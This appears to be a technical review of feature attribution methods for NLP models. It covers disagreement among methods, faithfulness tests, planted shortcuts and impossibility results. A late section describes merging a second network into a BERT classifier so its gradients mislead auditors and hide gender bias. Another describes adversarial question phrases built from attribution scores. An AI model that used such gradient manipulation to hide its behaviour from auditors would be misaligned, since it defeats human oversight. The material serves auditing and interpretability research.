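Tau can make a conflict look worse than it is because it gives every pair of words the same weight. A sentence of 25 words has 300 pairs, and 231 of them involve only the 22 least important words. If two methods ranked the top three words identically and ordered the rest at random, tau would average 0.23. In one SST-2 sentence that Neely and colleagues print, nearly all the methods highlight "technically" (IG is the exception), yet the average tau is 0.01.

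The BiLSTM's higher agreement figures fit Taimeskhanov and Garreau's finding that complete, linear methods satisfying the dummy axiom give nearly the same scores when a model is nearly linear. A single-layer BiLSTM can classify most film reviews by roughly adding up the evidence from each word. For sentence pairs, Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM also multiplies and subtracts the two sentences' vectors, so a word's effect depends on the other sentence, and agreement falls. DistilBERT mixes information between words in every layer, even for a single review.

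The contrast is clearest for DeepLIFT, whose agreement with IG on SST-2 is 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which the two methods approach each other, including the absence of skip connections, and warn that the result doesn't automatically extend to transformers, which include DistilBERT.

Grad-SHAP is the sampled form of expected gradients, and with a single padding baseline its exact score is the IG score. The tau of 0.50 between IG and Grad-SHAP for DistilBERT, in the Grad-SHAP column, therefore reflects sampling error, noise added to the input or an inaccurate integral, rather than a difference in how the two methods define importance. This error seems to have a limited effect on comparisons with other methods, since on the same data Grad-SHAP's agreement with LIME is 0.24, only slightly below IG's 0.29.

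Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, also agree little, although both are supposed to approximate Shapley values. Their tau for DistilBERT on SST-2 is 0.04.

### Attention weights as explanations

Neely and colleagues were testing an argument from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both conditions, mostly on BiLSTM models for classification, question answering and natural language inference.

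Their gradient score was the absolute derivative of the output with respect to a word's entry in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, this equals the absolute value of gradient times input. Its average tau with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. Average tau between leave-one-out and attention was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, but shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that changed the output by at most 0.01. The main exception was a model that recognized diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, the prediction apparently depended on a few words, and moving attention away from them changed it.

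They suggest that the encoder causes the mismatch. A BiLSTM's vector for "waste" already contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position is also attention to those words. When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, tau with the gradient score rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of this rise follows from their setup, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which makes each word's gradient in the simpler model proportional to its attention weight. Leave-one-out doesn't have this complication, and it also agreed much better with attention in the simpler model.

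In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged are weak evidence if the trained model would never produce them. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely for the model and that several explanations of a prediction might be plausible at once.

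The comparison with gradients is even less decisive. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the DistilBERT and BiLSTM study, reports averages over all five datasets, excluding pairs in which one method is a variant of the other. For DistilBERT, attention had an average tau of 0.17 with the other methods, which averaged only 0.11 with one another. If low agreement were a reason to reject attention, it would also be a reason to reject LIME, IG and DeepLIFT.

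The same study has better evidence against using attention to explain the BiLSTM. When Neely and colleagues gave every word the same attention weight, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five datasets. Weights that barely affect accuracy are unlikely to show which words decided the model's predictions. In DistilBERT, equal weights lowered accuracy on MNLI from 78% to 60%, so attention clearly matters there, but that doesn't show that the weights measure each word's importance.

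Recent work mostly combines attention with other information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* cites a study in which averaging attention over all heads did nearly as well as fitting a surrogate model (LIME's approach) for some language models but not for others. The paper's own method therefore learns a separate coefficient for each head, which takes about 64,000 forward passes of training.

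Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, discard negative gradients, and compute Shapley values from the results. In their simplest version, the value of a group of words is the sum of the words' separate contributions. Each word's Shapley value then equals its own contribution, so the Shapley calculation doesn't change the scores, which are gradient times attention, averaged over heads and layers.

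### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

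Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both methods, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user selects.

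For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news into four topics and explained its predictions on 7,600 test examples. They compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02, and rank agreement is sensitive to trivial differences. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, the top lists share ten of 11 words but have a rank agreement of zero, because every shared word has moved down one place.

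Feature agreement is a less fragile measure. It reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 by chance. Gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. This held by a wide margin even for IG, which agreed least with the other gradient methods.

For a neural network trained on criminal records with only seven features, gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, and plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair is meant to measure saliency, while the second measures sensitivity.

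Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 participants conflicting explanations from this network and asked which they would trust. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7%. Common reasons were the theory behind a method, its publication date and whether the result matched intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

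### Cut-offs and phrases

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared how different methods explained DistilBERT's predictions on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words. LIME and Partition SHAP, which both mask words, agreed most. All pairs that included gradient times input or "Integrated Gradient" were in the group with the lowest agreement.

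The type of model probably explains much of the contrast with Krishna and colleagues, who used an LSTM. Neely and colleagues also found that IG agreed well with DeepLIFT on a recurrent network but poorly on DistilBERT.

The definition of IG may also contribute to the disagreement. Kamp and colleagues list "Integrated Gradient" and "Integrated Gradient × Input" as separate methods. The standard IG formula already multiplies the average gradient by the displacement from the baseline, so their "Integrated Gradient", which had the lowest agreement, appears to be the average gradient alone, which measures sensitivity and doesn't satisfy completeness. "Integrated Gradient × Input" agreed somewhat better with the other methods.

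Any comparison of top words also depends on $k$, the number of words in each list. Kamp and colleagues give each word the share of methods that select it, then average over all words that at least one method selected. For two lists of $k$ words with $o$ words in common, this simplifies to

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{k}{2k - o},$$

which is 0.5 if the lists have no word in common and 1 if they are identical. With four words per list, sharing two gives 0.67. Longer lists overlap more by chance, and lists that contain the whole sentence always agree perfectly.

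A fixed $k$ can also include one word and leave out another with almost the same score. Kamp and colleagues therefore select every word that scores above the sentence average and above both of its neighbors, so the length of the list depends on the scores. Compared with a fixed list of four words, about as many as people marked, this rule improved agreement for gradient times input and IG by at most 0.02. The rule can never select two adjacent words, because each would have to score higher than the other, so it can't select both words of a negation such as "not good".

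Methods may also pick different words from the same phrase. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". When plain gradients selected the noun, gradient times input selected the determiner almost half the time. Punctuation marks made up about a tenth of the top four choices of gradient times input and both versions of IG, though they are unlikely to help the model decide whether two sentences contradict each other. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find roughly where the evidence is but not the exact word.

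They therefore divided each sentence into short phrases, or spans, and counted a span as selected if it contained any selected token. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for spans. By the formula above, these correspond to overlaps of about 36% and 55%. The researchers estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, so the improvement seems real on average.

Kamp and colleagues tested whether agreement was above chance by shuffling each method's scores and comparing the result with the original. The two methods with the lowest agreement did not exceed chance. Chance agreement is higher for IG and gradient times input because the rule selects about seven tokens for them, compared with about five for LIME.

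| Method | Tokens, other methods | Tokens, shuffled scores | Spans, other methods | Spans, shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradient | 0.58–0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.58–0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66 |
| Plain gradient | 0.58–0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.57–0.78 | 0.57 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.65 |
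| Partition SHAP | 0.56–0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.64 |

"Integrated Gradient" agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of its own scores, for both tokens and spans. Under a stricter rule, which compares each score with the average of the positive scores only, its lists shrank to three or four tokens, and all the methods agreed with one another more than with shuffled scores.

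Whether spans are the right unit depends on the task. If one method picks "the" and the other picks "ships" in the same span, counting this as agreement loses little, but if they pick "not" and "good", it hides a difference that a user may want to understand.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons are small or measure something other than agreement, but they don't suggest that the conflict has gone away. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, returned to DistilBERT and SST-2. IG highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", attention rollout often favored punctuation and the [CLS] marker, and Kernel SHAP varied between runs. Kancharla concluded that IG was the most reliable of the three. However, IG has no random step, so repeated runs on the same text must agree, and Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words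 seemed plausible.

*DMDIntel* (2026) compares top-ranked tokens for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on a negative sentence and an example of hate speech. SHAP ranked "trash" first in the negative sentence for Llama. IG's rankings differed more between the two models. This could be a weakness of IG, but the models may rely on different words, in which case a faithful method should give different rankings.

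Tan and colleagues compared plain gradients with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation on 60 failures of language models. Altering tokens that scored high under either form of relevance propagation corrected all 60 failures, and altering those that scored high under plain gradients corrected 58. The gradient scores were more spread out, and when a model had to choose between a comma and "and", they were worse at identifying the instruction that should have settled the choice. This comparison did not include IG.

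The clearest agreement figures are for features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For 116 of these features on SST-2, the rankings from IG, a second gradient method and SHAP had Spearman correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. A Spearman correlation of 0.42 typically corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.29, which is what Neely and colleagues found for IG and LIME on the same dataset.

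The weights of the classifier trained on these features had almost no correlation with the scores from any of the three methods. This is not surprising, since a weight does not measure how active a feature is.

### Conflicts that come from settings

Users can get conflicting scores without changing methods. When Nguyen changed the baseline and output for IG in OLMoE, the old and new rankings agreed at a tau of only about 0.4, well below the agreement between IG and DeepLIFT for the BiLSTM on film reviews. The number of steps also varies widely, from 20 to 1,000 for transformers according to Aghababaei and colleagues.

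LIME depends just as much on its settings. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to replace the removed words with fluent alternatives, so the text isn't left broken. On SST-2, this raised a measure of agreement between the scores and the words people marked by 34%, to 0.681. The original LIME must have scored about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. IG scored 0.665. Changing how LIME replaces words mattered about ten times as much as choosing between the improved LIME and IG, at least for plausibility.

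How signs are handled can create a conflict by itself. Suppose IG gives three words scores of 3, 0.1 and −2, and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both methods rank the words in the same order if IG scores are compared by absolute value. If the signs are kept, the third word drops to last place for IG, and Kendall's tau falls from 1 to ⅓. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

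Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering the input and a definition of feature absence. This is a good reason to align the settings before comparing methods, but taken literally it goes too far. Methods that shared all of these choices would rarely give different scores, except through numerical error.

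Suppose a user fixes the output and the baseline, sums each word's signed scores, and increases the number of steps and samples until the scores settle. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can then differ only if words interact, since both use only whole words and baselines. The Shapley value and IG can differ only because of how the model treats inputs partway between a word and its baseline. IG and gradient times input can differ only if the gradient changes along the path.

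For the model $g$, leave-one-out minus Shapley is $(-1, -1)$ because "not" and "good" interact. IG minus Shapley is $(-⅓, ⅓)$, which comes from the square in $a^2$ and would be zero for the original model. Gradient times input minus IG is $(-8/3, -4/3)$ because the slope at the real text is far from the average slope. In a full-size model, exact Shapley values take too much computation for all but very short texts, so they would have to be estimated by sampling, and the sampling error would make these differences less precise.

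### Should agreement count as evidence?

Kamp and colleagues argued in 2024, with some caution, that if most attribution methods select the same words and one selects others, the majority is more likely to be faithful. They reasoned that in science, a result is more credible if different procedures reproduce it. On this basis they speculated that IG and gradient times input were among the less faithful methods in their study.

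Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test of quality. The test makes sense only if there is one ideal ranking of words that every good method should approach, and they doubt that there is. For example, if two words together make a pair of sentences contradictory, there is no reason to rank one above the other. Low agreement may then mean only that several rankings are equally faithful.

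The reproducibility argument works only if the methods could have gone wrong independently. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most in Kamp and colleagues' study, but both mask words, so the same unfamiliar texts may mislead both, and their agreement is weak as independent confirmation. Counting how many methods agree also fails for the original "not good" model, where leave-one-out and gradient times input give exactly the same answer, while IG and the Shapley value both give exactly the same different one. Adding Sequential IG would break the tie, but only because it computes the leave-one-out score again.

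As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommended in 2022 trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but their intuition would count against a faithful explanation of a model that uses an odd shortcut, such as treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

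Agreement between methods is more useful as a check on a specific claim. All four methods rank "not" first for $g$, so that conclusion doesn't depend on whether the user deletes words, adds them in different orders or fades them in. The claim that "good" supports a positive sentiment depends on using IG, and a user who reports it should say so.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, which lets developers choose how much disagreement to accept. This could be worthwhile if it made the model simpler, since methods agree on nearly linear models. But when a model has been trained to make two methods give the same scores, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

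## How can one test which scores to believe?

Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores are right, so researchers usually test each method against the model, mostly with deletion metrics. But something has to take the place of a deleted word, so a deletion test raises the same problem as choosing a baseline.

### The replacement in a deletion test

Suppose a model adds up a separate function of each word's vector. Replacing the first word with padding lowers the output by 3, and replacing it with [MASK] lowers it by 1. Replacing the second word with either token lowers the output by 2. In such a model, IG's score for a word equals the drop from replacing that word with the baseline token, so IG ranks the first word higher with a padding baseline and the second word higher with a [MASK] baseline. A deletion test that inserts padding would favor the first ranking,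 and one that inserts [MASK] would favor the second.

Sanyal and Ren used padding both as the baseline and as the replacement in the log-odds test. This is fair to IG and Discretized IG, which share the baseline, but it may put gradient times input at a disadvantage. The choice of padding can't explain all of IG's lead over gradient times input, because IG also had higher comprehensiveness in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset, and that metric removes words instead of padding them.

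Enguehard describes all the metrics as masking words and refers to Sanyal and Ren for the details. The log-odds of gradient times input shifted, so the replacement used in the log-odds test probably changed along with the baseline. If so, the test was again matched to the methods that used that baseline.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a given set of interventions, such as replacing a token with [MASK]. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of those interventions to within a given tolerance, so the same scores can be faithful for one replacement and unfaithful for another. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked texts in training. Masking is therefore not valid for an ordinary classifier that never saw masked texts, whichever attribution method is being tested.

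These tests are harder to interpret for generated text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to whole sentences, and notes that a model can write plausible text from memory after the selected sentences are removed. A small change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use those sentences originally. The results also depend on how the change is measured. Methods that simply match words did better when the researchers compared the old and new text by cosine similarity, which rewards shared wording.

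Many comparisons of attribution methods still rely on deletion tests. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the graphs beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, which cover five underlying attribution methods, two models, two datasets and two metrics. Both metrics alter the input and measure the model's response, so a weakness they share could affect all 40 results.

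### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A test with a known answer avoids this problem. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* trained classifiers to rely on particular tokens and then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens first.

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Insert them into copies of real texts, relabel the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which grows by 20%.
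3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts whose labels follow the rule. The first model should be almost always right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model and count how many of the planted tokens are at the top of the ranking.

The researchers used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They applied each rule to two collections of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and to Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. The models trained with shortcuts correctly labeled at least 99.7% of the rule-based test texts, compared with 50% for the models trained without them.

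The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. The top means the first token for the first rule and the first two for the others. The averages cover all nine pairings of dataset and rule. IG's token baseline was [MASK] for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, average | BERT, range | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.61 |
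| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.82 |
| IG, logit, token baseline, 100 steps | 0.65 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.84 |
| IG, logit, token baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.66 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.84 |
| IG, logit, zero baseline, 100 steps | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.88 |
| IG, logit, zero baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.88 |
| IG, probability, token baseline, 100 steps | 0.43 | 0.27–0.80 | 0.80 |
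| IG, probability, token baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.46 | 0.28–0.80 | 0.80 |
| IG, probability, zero baseline, 100 steps | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.81 |
| IG, probability, zero baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.81 |

For BERT, the simple gradient norm beat every version of IG by a wide margin. For the LSTM, IG computed on the logit with a zero baseline had the highest average in the table, and the gradient norm did worst, often finding only one token of each pair. A test on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of how well these methods work on another.

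IG's settings mattered a great deal for BERT. When a single planted token decided whether a comment was toxic, IG's precision ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 across the eight versions, though the number of steps made almost no difference. With logits, a padding baseline did worse on BERT than [MASK] in eight of the nine cases. This supports Enguehard's preference for [MASK] with evidence that doesn't come from deleting words.

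Precision may not show how far down the ranking a missing token is. For the two-token rule on IMDB, a reader using the best version of IG would have to go through the top 109 words on average to see both planted tokens, but only the top two with the gradient norm.

BERT's normalization may explain why IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases. If the researchers scaled the sum of the word and position embeddings up from zero, normalization would keep the output constant along nearly the whole path. The gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path would then be the gradient at the real text divided by $\alpha$. Averaging these gradients would multiply every word's gradient-times-input score by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same.

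The other odd result is that averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its norm reduced precision on BERT from 0.98 to about 0.42. The normalization layer subtracts each vector's mean, so adding the same amount to every coordinate doesn't change the output. The entries of a gradient taken before that layer therefore average to zero, apart from rounding error.

Planted shortcuts are easier to find than most real evidence because one or two tokens completely decide the label, whereas a review may praise a film in five places. The test also doesn't measure whether a method can tell evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, which a gradient norm can't do. The result is a good reason to try the gradient norm when looking for simple shortcuts in a BERT classifier, but it doesn't show that the norm explains every prediction better.

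### Predicting which edits break a model

One can also test attributions by using them to predict something nobody has yet observed. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used IG to find words that question-answering systems relied on too much or too little, then edited the questions accordingly. For the baseline, they replaced the question with padding and kept the accompanying image or table.

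In a system that answered questions about images, generic words such as "what", "many" and "not" often scored high. The researchers put these words into phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words", and put them before real questions. As a control, they used phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me".

| System | Original accuracy | After phrases with high-scoring words | After control phrases |
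|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

Each figure in the last two columns combines several phrases. The figures for tables combine four attack phrases but only two controls, which exaggerates the difference. But even individually, the attack phrases reduced accuracy more, to between 10.0% and 23.5%, compared with 29.5% to 32.3% for the controls.

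The third system found answers in a passage of text. Other researchers had tried to mislead such systems by adding a sentence that resembled an answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected this attack to fail when the added sentence left out one of the question's nouns or adjectives with a high IG score. In 1,000 attempts, the attack failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% of the time otherwise.

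These results show that IG scores carried information about the three systems, but not that IG was the best source of it, because the study didn't compare IG with any other attribution method. Leave-one-out might have found the same words. The researchers also wrote the phrases by hand, and a phrase containing "not" may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to its score.

### Known answers in newer models

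Later work also uses known answers to test the metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edited language models so that one of two explanations was known to be faithful, then checked whether faithfulness metrics scored it higher. On fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning, all the metrics tested often failed to beat a random baseline. The explanations were written sentences, not word scores, so the result doesn't apply directly to comprehensiveness or sufficiency. But a researcher could test either metric in the same way, for example by planting a shortcut and checking whether comprehensiveness is higher for the ranking that puts the shortcut first.

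*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. With a linear classifier on top, the correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects was 0.26 for IG, SHAP and a second gradient method. With a small neural network as the classifier, it was 0.28 for IG. The scores did not reliably predict the direction of an effect with either classifier, but the linear classifier's weights did, with a correlation of 0.41.

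An IG score and an intervention may disagree because the score measures the effect of moving a feature from the baseline to its current value, while the intervention measures the effect of moving it away from that value. For a linear classifier, a feature's IG score is its weight times the difference between its activation and the baseline. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score if its activation is below the baseline, even though raising the activation still raises the output.

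### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this kind of mismatch is unavoidable for a large group of methods. They considered a user who looks at one feature's score to learn how the model responds when that feature changes slightly, such as whether raising it raises or lowers the output.

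Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One possible output is $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

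The theorem generalizes this example. Let the user choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input, by any rule that depends only on the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP,

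$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores gives a sum of exactly 1.

The main assumptions are that the feature can vary around its current value, that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the small neighborhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores do reveal the behavior inside the neighborhood.

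IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is a different claim.

Bilodeau and colleagues had continuous features in mind, which resemble embedding coordinates more than words. But the same thing happens when one asks what deleting a word would do. In the models below, $a$ and $b$ mark the presence of "not" and "good", and every model outputs 0 for the empty text.

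| Model | "not" | "good" | "not good" | IG scores | Effect of deleting "good" from "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b - 2ab$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | Output rises by 1 |
| $-a$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | (−1, 0) | No change |
| $-2a - b + 2ab$ | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | Output falls by 1 |

The three models have the same IG scores and, because they are multilinear, the same Shapley values. A user who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether deleting "good" would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

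A worst-case theorem may not describe well the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether a feature's score predicted the direction of a small change, and whether it showed that the model was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

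Both tasks concern small changes near the input, which the gradient is well suited to measure. The study included no text and computed IG with only 20 steps. Its results don't contradict Mudrakarta and colleagues, who used IG to predict the effects of much larger edits.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to settle on a question and run the model until it is answered. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

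$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n} .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations are enough to reach 92%. For ten features that may vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for just over 90%, and the count grows exponentially with the number of features.

Many questions about text take less computation to answer because they involve only a few possible edits. A text of 25 words has 25 single deletions and 300 deletions of two words, so a user can try them all. The user still has to choose what replaces a deleted word, but that choice is part of the question. Someone who wants to know whether a reviewer's name affects a rating should replace the name with other names, not with padding. For longer texts, attributions can still help a user choose which of the many possible edits to try first.

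### Scores that jump

A score is also hard to trust if a tiny change in the input reverses it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example $F(x_1, x_2) = |x_2 - x_1|$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. At the input $(1, 1 + e)$, with $e$ small and positive, $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ all along the path, so the gradient is $(-1, 1)$ and the IG scores are $(-1,\ 1 + e)$. At $(1, 1 - e)$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the scores are $(1,\ -1 + e)$. The output is $e$ at both inputs, but the first score changes from −1 to +1.

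Suppose instead that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the slope in feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, and the feature's range has width $r$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that its IG score then changes by at most

$$M + \tfrac{1}{2} r L$$

per unit of distance. Networks with smooth activation functions can satisfy these conditions, but $L$ may be so large that the guarantee has little practical value. Words also change in jumps, so replacing one with a synonym moves its embedding a finite distance, and the scores may change a lot even in a smooth model.

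Retraining a model can also change the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. If two equally accurate classifiers rely on different words, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one classifier, unless it leaves those words unranked.

### Models built to mislead

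Someone who controls a model's weights can also change its gradients on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small second network to have very large gradients at chosen words while giving every class about the same score. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. The merged model made the same predictions as the original classifier for 99% of texts in sentiment analysis and 98% in natural language inference, but the second network dominated its gradients.

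The table shows the percentage of texts in which the first word had the highest score. For the rows marked "flattened", the researchers also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients before merging it.

| Model | Gradient times input, absolute | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original | 8.3 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment, merged | 99.5 | 98.3 | 2.8 |
| Sentiment, merged and flattened | 99.7 | 98.9 | 47.8 |
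| Inference, original | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Inference, merged | 98.3 | 97.1 | 2.5 |
| Inference, merged and flattened | 99.4 | 98.2 | 5.6 |

The same trick could hide bias. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians using biographies in which gender was a strong clue. On gradient times input, gender pronouns scored 15% above the average word before the merger and 56% below average afterward. They still scored well above average on IG after the merger.

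Linearity and completeness explain IG's resistance better than implementation invariance, the axiom Wang and colleagues credit because the original and merged models are almost the same function. Implementation invariance covers only functions that are exactly the same. Linearity makes the merged model's scores the sum of the two networks' scores, and completeness makes the second network's scores add up to almost zero if its output hardly changes between baseline and text.

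Completeness limits only the sum of the scores, however, so single words could still get misleading ones. Wang and colleagues did not train their second network to distort IG's scores, but the flattened sentiment model shows that IG can be affected anyway. An attack aimed at IG might well have a larger effect.

LIME and leave-one-out use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients can't affect them, although other attacks can fool LIME. Wang and colleagues recommend using methods that differ as much as possible. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should include at least one method that doesn't use gradients.

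### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey attribute disagreements between methods to choices such as the baseline, the path and, for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, the quantity passed back through the network. They propose that every study state these choices. The experiments on text suggest that studies should report more detail than this.

| What to report | Why it matters |
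|---|---|
| Whether the scores explain a logit, a probability or a log-probability | On BERT, changing from logit to probability reduced IG's average precision from 0.66 to 0.46 with a [MASK] baseline |
| The baseline vector, and whether it also replaces special tokens and positions | Changing from [MASK] to zero reduced the same figure from 0.66 to 0.44 |
| The number of steps and the completeness gap | More steps made little difference in the shortcut tests, but the gap remained large in a mixture-of-experts model |
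| How the scores of embedding dimensions become word scores | For plain gradients on BERT, the norm found 98% of planted tokens and the mean about 42% |
| The replacement in any deletion test, and the results with a second replacement | A test can favor the method whose baseline it uses |
| The results of a random ranking and of leave-one-out | A complicated method may do no better than a simple one |

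A study that recommends a method for finding shortcuts should plant some in a model of the same type, since results for an LSTM didn't hold for BERT. Some of the planted rules should involve two words, because gradient times input found every shortcut in the LSTM that relied on one token, but only 35% of the planted tokens when the rule needed two of them in a long review.

If the scores lead to a claim about a particular word, the study should test that claim by changing the word. For the classifier that seemed to treat "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, the study would replace "charles" with other names in a few hundred questions and report how often the predicted answer type changes.
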